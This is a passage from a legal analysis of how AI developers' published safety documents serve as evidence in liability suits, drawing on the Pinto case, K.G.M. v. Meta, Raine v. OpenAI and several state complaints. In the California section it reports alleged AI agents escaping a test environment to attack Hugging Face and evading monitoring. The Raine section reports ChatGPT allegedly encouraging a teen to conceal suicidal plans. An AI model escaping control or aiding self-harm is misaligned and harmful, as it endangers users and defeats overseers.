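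The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not mention the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The fryer company met both conditions. A state court hearing the patient's claim would not have to use this test, but the same reasoning easily applies.

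Suppose a safety researcher proposes testing the chatbot on dosage questions, and a manager writes back that the company should not create that record before launch. The reply suggests that the manager expected a bad result, and it may look worse to a jury than the result would have. Even if the manager says this by phone, the researcher can testify about it.

The patient may not need to prove wilful blindness, because complaints from users or a competitor's published tests of a similar model might be enough to make the risk obvious under the Restatement. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), a lawyer's presentation, lists the kinds of product cases that have led to punitive damages, including cases in which a company knew that its product increased the risk of harm but did not study its safety adequately.

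Ignorance protects a company from a finding of recklessness if the company had no reason to suspect a problem. A developer that never thought about dosage errors may have been careless, but it did not consciously disregard them. Ignorance offers less protection against a negligence claim, so the recklessness standard gives developers a stronger incentive not to look for failures. This protection is hard to exploit on purpose, though, because a manager who decides which tests to avoid usually has some idea of what they would find.

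### The Pinto case

The most famous punitive award for a documented danger came in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1981. In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and a car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with permanent disfigurement.

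Ford had crash-tested the Pinto, and at 21 miles per hour the fuel tank had punctured and leaked. In other tests at the same speed, a rubber bladder inside the tank stopped the leaks. According to the court, a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 per car in total. They would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray's.

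Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, also testified for the plaintiffs that senior management knew about the tank's defects and went ahead to save money. Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. In April 1971, one of Ford's vice presidents chaired a meeting about a report on how much the company would save by deferring fixes. Two engineers had told Copp they knew of the defects but had no power to change the design. The court held that their lack of power did not help Ford, because people with managerial authority had decided not to act.

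The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million in punitive damages, and the Court of Appeal upheld the smaller award. The appeals court's account of the facts is one-sided because a court reviewing a verdict resolves conflicting evidence in favor of the side that won.

One of Ford's arguments on appeal could help AI developers. The trial judge had told jurors that they could infer malice from conscious disregard of the "possible results" of Ford's conduct. Ford objected that this standard would condemn nearly every design decision, because a safer design is almost always possible. The appeals court agreed that the rule should refer to probable injury, but held that the wording had not affected the verdict. Under that rule, a developer could not be punished for disregarding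 a harm merely because its system card listed the harm as possible.

People who have heard of the Pinto usually remember a different document, a 1973 analysis in which Ford employees calculated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million in harm, with each death valued at $200,000. Journalists presented this as the calculation behind a decision to let Pinto drivers burn. The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged that account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The analysis covered cars and light trucks in general rather than the Pinto, did not deal with rear-end collisions, and took the $200,000 figure from the regulator. The trial judge in *Grimshaw* had kept it from the jury. Ford also produced it after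 Gray's death, so it could not have influenced the design of her car.

The Court of Appeal wrote that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits." But the 1971 report it relied on covered the cost of meeting a proposed federal standard and the savings from delay, and the court's description of it includes no price for a life. The evidence against Ford was that its managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous, knew that fixes were cheap, and sold the car anyway. That is much closer to the last row of the table than to a company being punished for carefully calculating costs.

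*Grimshaw* is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because a plaintiff today needs stronger proof of malice than Grimshaw did. Ford asked for a jury instruction requiring clear and convincing evidence of malice, and the courts refused. California later wrote that standard into section 3294.

### How jurors react to a cost calculation

Even if the popular version of the Pinto story is wrong, jurors might still punish a company for weighing money against lives. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with almost 500 jury-eligible people. Each considered a car accident. Versions of the scenario differed in whether the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits before deciding against it, and in how it had done that analysis.

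Under Judge Hand's formula, a sound analysis of this kind should help the company, but the mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had analyzed the risk. *Corporate Risk Analysis* also reports that companies paid more if they put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, even though the higher value would have led them to approve more safety improvements. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, with jurors using the company's number as a starting point for their award.

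Viscusi began with real verdicts. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi suspects that jurors compare the 50 cents with the child's death, when they should compare the total cost for all the vehicles with the small chance of an accident in each.

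The same could happen to the chatbot's developer. It rejected a $5 million fix, which comes to 50 cents for each of the chatbot's 10 million medical conversations a year. A lawyer for the injured patient would probably emphasize the 50 cents rather than the $5 million.

The experiment is not a reliable forecast of real awards, because the participants answered as individuals, heard no witnesses, and chose awards that no one had to pay. Deliberation might not make them more lenient, though. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book that Viscusi co-wrote, reports that awards in the book's experiments became larger and more variable when people decided as juries. In a follow-up in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the analysis was presented at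 trial.

Judges provide a check that the experiment left out. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors did. The trial judge in the General Motors case cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion, and a federal appeals court threw out the award against Chrysler in 2001. But a verdict stands until a court reduces or overturns it, and the company may settle for more because of it.

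The experiment also compared companies that had done a cost-benefit analysis with companies that had not. It did not test whether recording a failure is worse than leaving it unrecorded. A table of failure rates in a system card doesn't assign a dollar value to anyone's life, so Viscusi's result applies more directly to an internal memo that explains why a fix was too expensive. That memo is the developer's best evidence that it thought about the risk, and a judge may accept it as proof of care, but it might offend a jury. A memo that also describes how the fix would have affected other users, for example by making the model refuse their harmless medical questions, would probably be easier to defend than one that discusses only money.

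In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the public anger over the Pinto. MacCoun gives the popular account of that case, in which Ford rejected an $11 alteration based on a cost-benefit analysis. Nine years after Schwartz's article, that story still influenced how even specialists thought about corporate risk analysis.

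### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A recent California trial shows how a jury treated a technology company's internal research. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who began using social media compulsively at age six, sued Meta and Google, the owners of Instagram and YouTube, for negligence and failure to warn. She blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for her anxiety and depression.

In November, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to end the case before trial. The companies' main arguments concerned legal protections for online content and causation, neither of which depends much on what the companies knew. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the jury decide whether the apps' design or their content had harmed K.G.M. On the warning claim, Kuhl cited testimony from K.G.M.'s mother that she had learned of the dangers from a television program and would never have given her daughter a phone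 had she known earlier.

At trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal documents to show that executives knew about and discussed the products' addictive effects on children. Armstrong Teasdale (2026), a law firm, describes Meta's studies of child and teenage users, including one called Project Myst, as key evidence on whether the company designed its products carelessly and failed to warn families. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified for about eight hours and was cross-examined about internal documents, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a statement from the plaintiff's side.

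On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. According to the *Verdict Form*, the jury also found, by clear and convincing evidence, that each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The jurors then added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from Google. They were not unanimous, but a California civil verdict needs only nine of twelve votes.

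The punitive award was tiny for companies this large. The Daily Journal reported that jurors heard that Meta had about $217 billion in stockholder equity and Google's parent company had about $415 billion. Meta's share of the award was about 0.001% of its equity, whereas Ford's $3.5 million had been about 0.05% of its net worth. The verdict matters more for the thousands of similar suits still pending, because plaintiffs can use the same documents in many of them.

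On June 9, Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial (Insurance Journal, 2026). She also upheld the punitive award, citing substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users," according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center.

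Jurors don't give reasons on a verdict form, so nobody can tell how much the research contributed compared with the executives' testimony or the design of the apps. Some lawyers already see the case as a model for suits against AI companies. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that OpenAI's published research on why models invent facts makes the company's knowledge of the problem public. That helps to prove knowledge, but a plaintiff seeking punitive damages would also need to show that OpenAI disregarded a probable injury. General research on a failure mode is weak evidence of that. The documents in K.G.M.'s case, by contrast, were about the children who used the products, and her lawyers could argue that Meta had hidden the danger from the children's parents.

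Both companies appealed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second test case in Los Angeles might have shown whether another jury would react the same way, but Meta settled during jury selection in October, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled in November.

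## How lawsuits against AI developers have used published safety documents

K.G.M.'s lawyers could show jurors Meta's internal research because her case had gone through discovery. Few suits against AI developers have reached that stage, so the lawyers bringing them have had to rely on published system cards, blog posts, technical reports and executives' warnings to argue about what the companies knew. They often ask the court to infer much more than the company wrote.

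### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, brings claims for design defect, failure to warn and negligence, among others, and quotes several OpenAI publications to show what the company knew.

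The lawyers' most specific evidence comes from the system card for a later model, GPT-5, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2025. The card included scores for GPT-4o. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o passed 100% of tests that used a single harmful request, but 73.5% of tests that used conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. They argue that OpenAI "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed the danger.

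OpenAI published the lower score almost four months after Adam died, so it does not show that anyone at the company knew the failure rate while he was using ChatGPT. It is better evidence for the family's claims about what OpenAI should have known. *Borel* requires manufacturers to test their products, and a test before the May 2024 launch similar to the 2025 test of longer conversations might well have found the problem too.

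The date matters less for the design defect claim, because the score describes how the product behaved. But OpenAI could answer that it updates its models often, so the GPT-4o it tested for the card may have differed from the one Adam used. It could also point out that the two scores come from different tests. If the questions in the longer conversations were harder, their length explains only part of the drop.

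OpenAI could have left GPT-4o out of the card. Developers include an older model's scores so that readers can judge whether the new one is safer. Here, the comparison gave the family's lawyers a failure rate for a product that hundreds of millions of people had been using. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to drop the older model's scores, which would leave readers unable to measure the improvement.

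The family's lawyers also rely on the blog post in which OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They call it an admission. Because OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time," they allege that it either discovered the weakness in testing and released the model anyway, or learned of it in the months after launch. Either way, they allege, OpenAI kept the product on the market and hid the flaw from customers, the public and regulators.

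This allegation mainly supports the failure-to-warn claims, and could also support punitive damages. It works only if OpenAI learned of the weakness before April 11. If its staff discovered it in June 2025, for example, the post would not show that they knew about it while Adam was alive, and the family would have to argue that they should have known.

Adam's parents would very probably have sued OpenAI even if it had never published a system card, because their case starts from his own conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI published its blog post on the day the family sued, so the timing does not support the idea that the post prompted the suit. The system card had been public for 19 days by then, and the amended complaint implies that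 the original complaint already used it, since the lawyers claim that OpenAI admitted the weakness only after their suit had exposed the single-prompt testing.

The lawyers use the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, as a different kind of evidence. The February 12, 2025 version warned that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions," and gave self-harm instructions as an example. The lawyers argue that OpenAI was acknowledging that its approach was inherently dangerous. Unlike the dates of the card and the blog post, the date of this version helps their case, because it is two months before Adam's death.

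Describing the risk is weak evidence that OpenAI disregarded it, though, because OpenAI was explaining its rules against that risk. The same version stated that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. Anyone who writes safety instructions has to name the danger, so if naming it proved disregard, all safety instructions would count against the people who wrote them.

The family has a stronger argument based on how the guidelines changed. From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care. The lawyers note that requests for copyrighted material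 still triggered a refusal. These changes help the design defect claim because OpenAI had already used a stricter rule, so one was evidently possible. OpenAI can reply that the newer instructions also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources, and that a chatbot that shuts down any mention of suicide may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI attributed the death to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable" use, and wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The blog post makes it harder to call the use unforeseeable, because in it OpenAI described how a long conversation about suicide could go wrong. The referrals are good evidence that the safeguards had some effect, and they also fit the pattern described in the post.

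### Florida's suit and the GPT-4 report

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under its unfair and deceptive trade practices law and for creating a public nuisance. Much of the case alleges deceptive advertising that made ChatGPT sound safer than it was. But the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also uses a technical document as evidence of when the company knew of the risks.

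In the report it published with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI warned that the model "may generate undesirable content", such as advice on how to commit a crime, in reply to an unsafe prompt. The state quotes this warning and alleges that "since at least 2023" the defendants have known that ChatGPT advises users on how best to commit dangerous acts. The state uses this allegation to support its claims that OpenAI unfairly failed to warn people and that Altman was personally reckless.

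The state has changed the meaning in a few places. OpenAI wrote that the model "may" give such advice, and the state alleges that it does. The state also put an ellipsis after the words "As with prior GPT models." In OpenAI's report, those words begin a sentence about using human feedback to train the model to behave better, and the passage goes on to describe further safeguards. The omission makes OpenAI appear to admit that all its models have had this flaw and that it did nothing.

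Even an accurate quotation would prove little about a particular injury. The report is about GPT-4, but the state alleges that the people it names, including Adam Raine, used GPT-4o. A statement that a chatbot sometimes helps with crimes is also general enough to cover a forged signature as well as a shooting. It is similar to the warning that "the model may be inaccurate," which did little to help the injured patient in the earlier example.

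Florida more narrowly uses a blog post from April 29, 2025, in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." The post identifies a model and a specific kind of misbehavior, but it concerns an update that OpenAI had released the previous week and then withdrawn. Adam Raine died before the update was released, so the post is not direct evidence about the version he used. Florida would need other evidence that earlier versions behaved the same way.

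The state also bases an allegation on the absence of a document. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the departing board members insisted on an independent investigation of his conduct. Citing press reports, the state alleges that the board never received a report on the investigation because nobody wrote one, and that people close to the inquiry thought it was designed to limit transparency. The investigation concerned Altman rather than a model, so the allegation is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat missing safety tests.

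In September, Florida went further and asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing new models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on. These states rely heavily on whistleblowers to show that OpenAI should have known about dangers in its products. They also cite what OpenAI admitted about a cyberattack in July, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

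### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In the July attack, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. In November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and asked the court to order the company to end the danger.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable," partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The warnings alone would prove only that OpenAI knew of the general danger, as did everyone who read them. To connect the warnings to this attack, the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment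 with exploitable flaws, and failed to monitor them properly while assuring the public that it was doing so.

The state's best allegation on foreseeability is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Staff who missed the signs may have been careless, but staff who saw them and carried on may have been reckless. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. That may help against a charge of recklessness, but the state uses it as proof that the company's monitoring was poor.

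California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI gave this number to a regulator rather than publishing it. Its value as evidence depends on when the incidents happened, how many tests OpenAI ran, and what it counted as losing control, none of which the state gives in its introduction. Incidents before July would help to show that OpenAI could have predicted the attack, whereas later ones could show only that the danger continued. Minor incidents, such as an agent opening a forbidden web page, would do little to show that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

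The state also complains that OpenAI refused to provide details of the incidents. According to the Attorney General, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's partial answer hurt it because the state uses the number as an admission and the missing details as evidence of obstruction. Fuller answers might have shown that most of the incidents were trivial, or they might have given the state several more attacks to sue over, and OpenAI's refusal is consistent with either.

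### Executives' warnings of catastrophe

On November 12, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order rather than damages.

Much of the introduction to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the defendants' own predictions as evidence that AI is dangerous. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." It also quotes a Google DeepMind paper that refers to harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." The nonprofits' lawyers add that the defendants "are not wrong."

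One of the quotations comes from a document that Anthropic had to write. Before its shares went on sale, the company warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. US securities law requires companies to disclose the main risks of an investment, and shareholders can sue a company that plays them down. If Anthropic had omitted the warning to avoid suits like the nonprofits', it would have risked a shareholder suit.

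The companies would have trouble denying that they knew about risks their own leaders describe in public. But the nonprofits cannot yet prove damage from a catastrophe that has not happened. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, though an organization can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that it diverted its own resources to deal with the problem. The nonprofits therefore also cite smaller incidents that have happened, including an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers were skeptical of suits of this general kind.

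### A system card as evidence of control

A lawyer can also use a system card to prove something other than what the developer knew. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license after ChatGPT told a woman named Dela Torre that her attorney's advice was wrong. A commentary from Stanford Law School predicts how the system card could be used in the case, though the insurer may argue something else.

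The forecast concerns Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A company relying on it wants to appear to be a neutral channel for that content. In a system card, OpenAI explains in detail how it shapes and filters its models' answers, and the commentator thinks a company that has published such an account will struggle to claim neutrality. OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the two are consistent, because Section 230 protects the company from suit while OpenAI uses the card to warn users about the product's limits. The commentator answers that a court should care about what the company built, regardless of what it disclosed.

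That answer makes the card less important. If the product's design decides the matter, the insurer can prove the design from the product itself, expert testimony and OpenAI's engineering records. Hardly anyone believes ChatGPT just passes along what other people wrote, and OpenAI would face the same difficulty if it had never published a card.

### How published documents compare with other evidence

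Published documents are easy to get and easy to use in court, but other evidence often proves more.

| Evidence | Example | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety document | The 73.5% score for GPT-4o | The company measured a type of failure | May be too general or too late |
| Chat log | Adam Raine's conversations | What the model told this user | May not show that anyone at the company saw it |
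| Safety alert about an account | A suspension of a user's account | The company had a warning about this user | Exists only if the company monitors its users |
| Employee's statement | Complaints about rushed testing | What managers decided, and why | May concern a different risk |
| Press report based on leaks | Accounts of the Altman investigation | Where to look in discovery | Anonymous sources are hard to use at trial |
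| Internal file | Meta's research on children | Who knew what, and when | Usually unavailable before discovery |

Most of the injury cases center on chat logs. The log in Adam Raine's case contains thousands of exchanges, and the plaintiffs can use it to argue both that the product was defective and that it contributed to his death. They allege that by April he was sending messages in more than 300 chats a day, and that ten times as many messages as before contained self-harm language. A general finding about long conversations is much more persuasive alongside a real conversation in which the safeguards failed as OpenAI had described.

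The strongest evidence that a company knew of a danger may be its own alert about a particular person. In a California case, a woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 over possible mass-casualty weapons activity, and that an employee reviewed the account and restored it the next day. In April 2026, a judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it was informed of the situation, a day before she sued. If her account of the August review is right, a jury could decide whether someone at OpenAI had been warned about the man without relying on a system card. A company that does no monitoring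 never creates such a record, but a plaintiff can then blame it for failing to monitor, as in the California attorney general's suit.

Both the Raine family and Florida quote an employee who recalled that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" GPT-4o. They also cite reports that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a day before a Google event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If the family can prove this, it would show that someone in charge made a choice, which a table of test scores cannot show. Punitive damages in California depend on showing such a choice.

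These statements have problems too. The team that described its work as "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, so its statement does not establish that OpenAI skipped tests for conversations about suicide. Several of the critics had left the company before they spoke. Courts generally treat an employee's statement as the company's own only if the employee made it while working there, so former staff would normally have to testify and face cross-examination. Much of Florida's material about Altman comes from a single *New Yorker* article based on interviews, some with unnamed sources. The state can use the article to identify witnesses to question, but it cannot prove its case with the article alone.

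The trials against Meta suggest that internal files matter most once a plaintiff can get them. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and the case ended in $375 million in civil penalties. Stanford Law School's commentator attributes both wins to discovery, citing employee warnings that Meta had disregarded. Published documents can help an AI suit reach discovery, but they probably matter less after that. A developer that stopped publishing would therefore make the complaint harder to write, but the most damaging documents would still be in its internal files.

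### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided, after hearing evidence, whether a safety document proves that an AI developer knew of or should have foreseen a user's death or injury. Two rulings from May 2025 come closest, and they support different answers.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose founders had previously worked at Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims.

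Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just recklessness in failing to know. She alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed defects in LaMDA, the model on which she says the founders built the app, and that several Google employees had researched the dangers to users. The court compared this with a case in which a bank's internal investigation had flagged a fraudster's accounts. It held that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

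Some of that research was public. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper on the risks of large language models whose authors included Google researchers, warned that people tend to find meaning and intention in text from a machine. Garcia quoted the paper to show what Google's employees had warned about. A court has therefore already allowed published safety research, alongside internal reports, to help support an allegation of actual knowledge. Garcia also used against Google its 2021 decision not to release LaMDA, which the company had attributed to its safety and fairness policies. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not at that stage consider evidence of what Google had done about the concerns afterwards.

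The court again relied on the defendants' awareness when it considered the negligence claim. Under Florida law, a person has a duty of care when they create a general and foreseeable risk to others and can control it. The court described the complaint as "replete with allegations that Defendants were aware of the inherent risks," and held that this was enough to allege a duty. Florida is one of the states where judges still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, so a developer's warnings can count against it before the case reaches a jury.

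But the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Nobody tested whether Google's research described the danger that harmed Sewell, or whether the people who read it knew what Character Technologies was selling. Probably nobody ever will, because the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January.

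OpenAI won the other case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, after both sides had a chance to gather evidence. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, arguing that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, rejected that argument and granted summary judgment, the ABA Journal reported.

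According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* found no authority for calling a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake." Under such a rule, OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been, and could not operate a chatbot. Walters, the plaintiff, had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes this standard as more demanding than negligence. An expert testified, without contradiction, that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce such errors, and the court gave it credit for those efforts and for warning users.

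This ruling is the clearest judicial answer so far to the argument in paragraph 161 of Florida's complaint, which treats a general limitation as proof of wrongdoing. But it is only one trial court's ruling on defamation, and other courts need not follow it. Goldman thought the case so weak that it offers limited lessons. The journalist did not believe the false statement, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Unlike Walters, the Raine family can point to a measured failure rate in a specific situation, a better test that OpenAI later used, and a stricter rule that it had dropped.

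The next rulings may come from San Francisco, where one court is now handling many of the private suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a February order combined twelve cases about delusions, suicide and other psychological harm. That order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers how to manage the cases, and the court does not seem to have ruled in them yet on what OpenAI knew. The proceeding was still growing in October. A ruling there on whether the blog post or the GPT-5 card can prove knowledge could affect many families at once. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI also failed to end a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself,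 though that decision only allows the case to continue.

A federal court in Florida may have to address foreseeability more directly. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also invoked the First Amendment. The widow responds that free speech does not protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

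OpenAI's argument is about one man's plan, which no system card could have revealed. His chat logs might show whether he described the plan clearly enough for the company's monitoring to catch it. But if the court follows *Garcia*'s approach to duty, it will first ask whether OpenAI created a general risk it could control. A sentence from 2023 about a model giving advice on crimes could help the widow on that question, even though OpenAI had never heard of the gunman. She would still have to prove that OpenAI took too little care and that better safeguards would have prevented the shooting.

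## When disclosure lowers liability

In these suits, plaintiffs use AI developers' disclosures as evidence against them, but other claims depend on what a company failed to disclose. A developer can be liable because it didn't warn users of a danger, because it told customers that a model was safer than it knew it to be, or because it kept a known problem from investors. In each case, disclosing the problem in time would have been at least a partial defense. California and the EU also now require the largest developers to publish or report certain risks, and New York will do so from January 2027.

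### Adequate warnings

If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the patient who took the wrong dose can argue that it was defective because it lacked an adequate warning. If the court treats it as a service, the patient can bring a similar claim in negligence. Either way, the patient also has to show that a better warning would probably have prevented the injury.

An accurate warning can still be inadequate. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a 26-year-old woman had a stroke after taking birth control pills for almost three years. The manufacturer had warned that the pills could cause fatal blood clots, and its booklet mentioned clots in the brain but never used the word "stroke." The woman testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known about the risk of stroke. Massachusetts's highest court held that a jury could find the warning inadequate and restored the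 verdict in her favor.

By the same reasoning, a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes may not protect the developer. A warning that the model sometimes recommends dangerous doses, shown when someone asks about a dose, would be much better. But the developer can write that warning only if it has tested for the failure.

Developers put their most specific statements about failures in system cards. Whether a card works as a warning depends on who needs it.

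The card does almost nothing for a teenager. It is on a different web page from the chatbot and written in technical language, and a teenager in distress is unlikely to act on a table of test scores. A parent might act on a plain warning during sign-up, as K.G.M.'s mother said she would have done. A user who never opened the card also can't base a claim on its wording. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim over an aspirin label because the child's mother had neither read it nor asked anyone to translate it. But a user can still argue that the developer put the warning where nobody would see it.

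A doctor is better able to use the card. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by warning the physician, who then advises the patient. The court in *MacDonald* made an exception for birth control pills, partly because women chose the pills themselves and often saw a doctor only once a year. That exception fits a consumer chatbot better than the rule does, because patients use the chatbot without a doctor. The rule fits better when a hospital gives its doctors a model. Even then, a doctor can't tell from "1 in 50,000 medical conversations" which drugs or patients to worry about.

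A company that builds its own service on a model is the best reader for the system card, because it has engineers who can understand the tests and a commercial reason to read them. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a broker had supplied raw asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer that already knew a great deal about it. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier can rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who eventually use the product, but must prove that it actually and reasonably did so. The broker had not proved this, and the court let the jury's verdict against it stand.

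If a telehealth company uses the model to advise patients, the developer should tell the company about the dosage failure and require it, by contract, to warn patients or block dosage questions. The developer can then argue that it reasonably relied on the company to do so. That argument weakens if the developer's logs show that the company is still answering dosage questions without a warning.

### Warnings after launch

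Developers learn about many failures only after launch. In many states, a manufacturer must then warn existing customers if a reasonable seller would do so. Under the Restatement (Third), a reasonable seller would give a warning when four conditions are met: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people in danger and assume they don't know about the risk; it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

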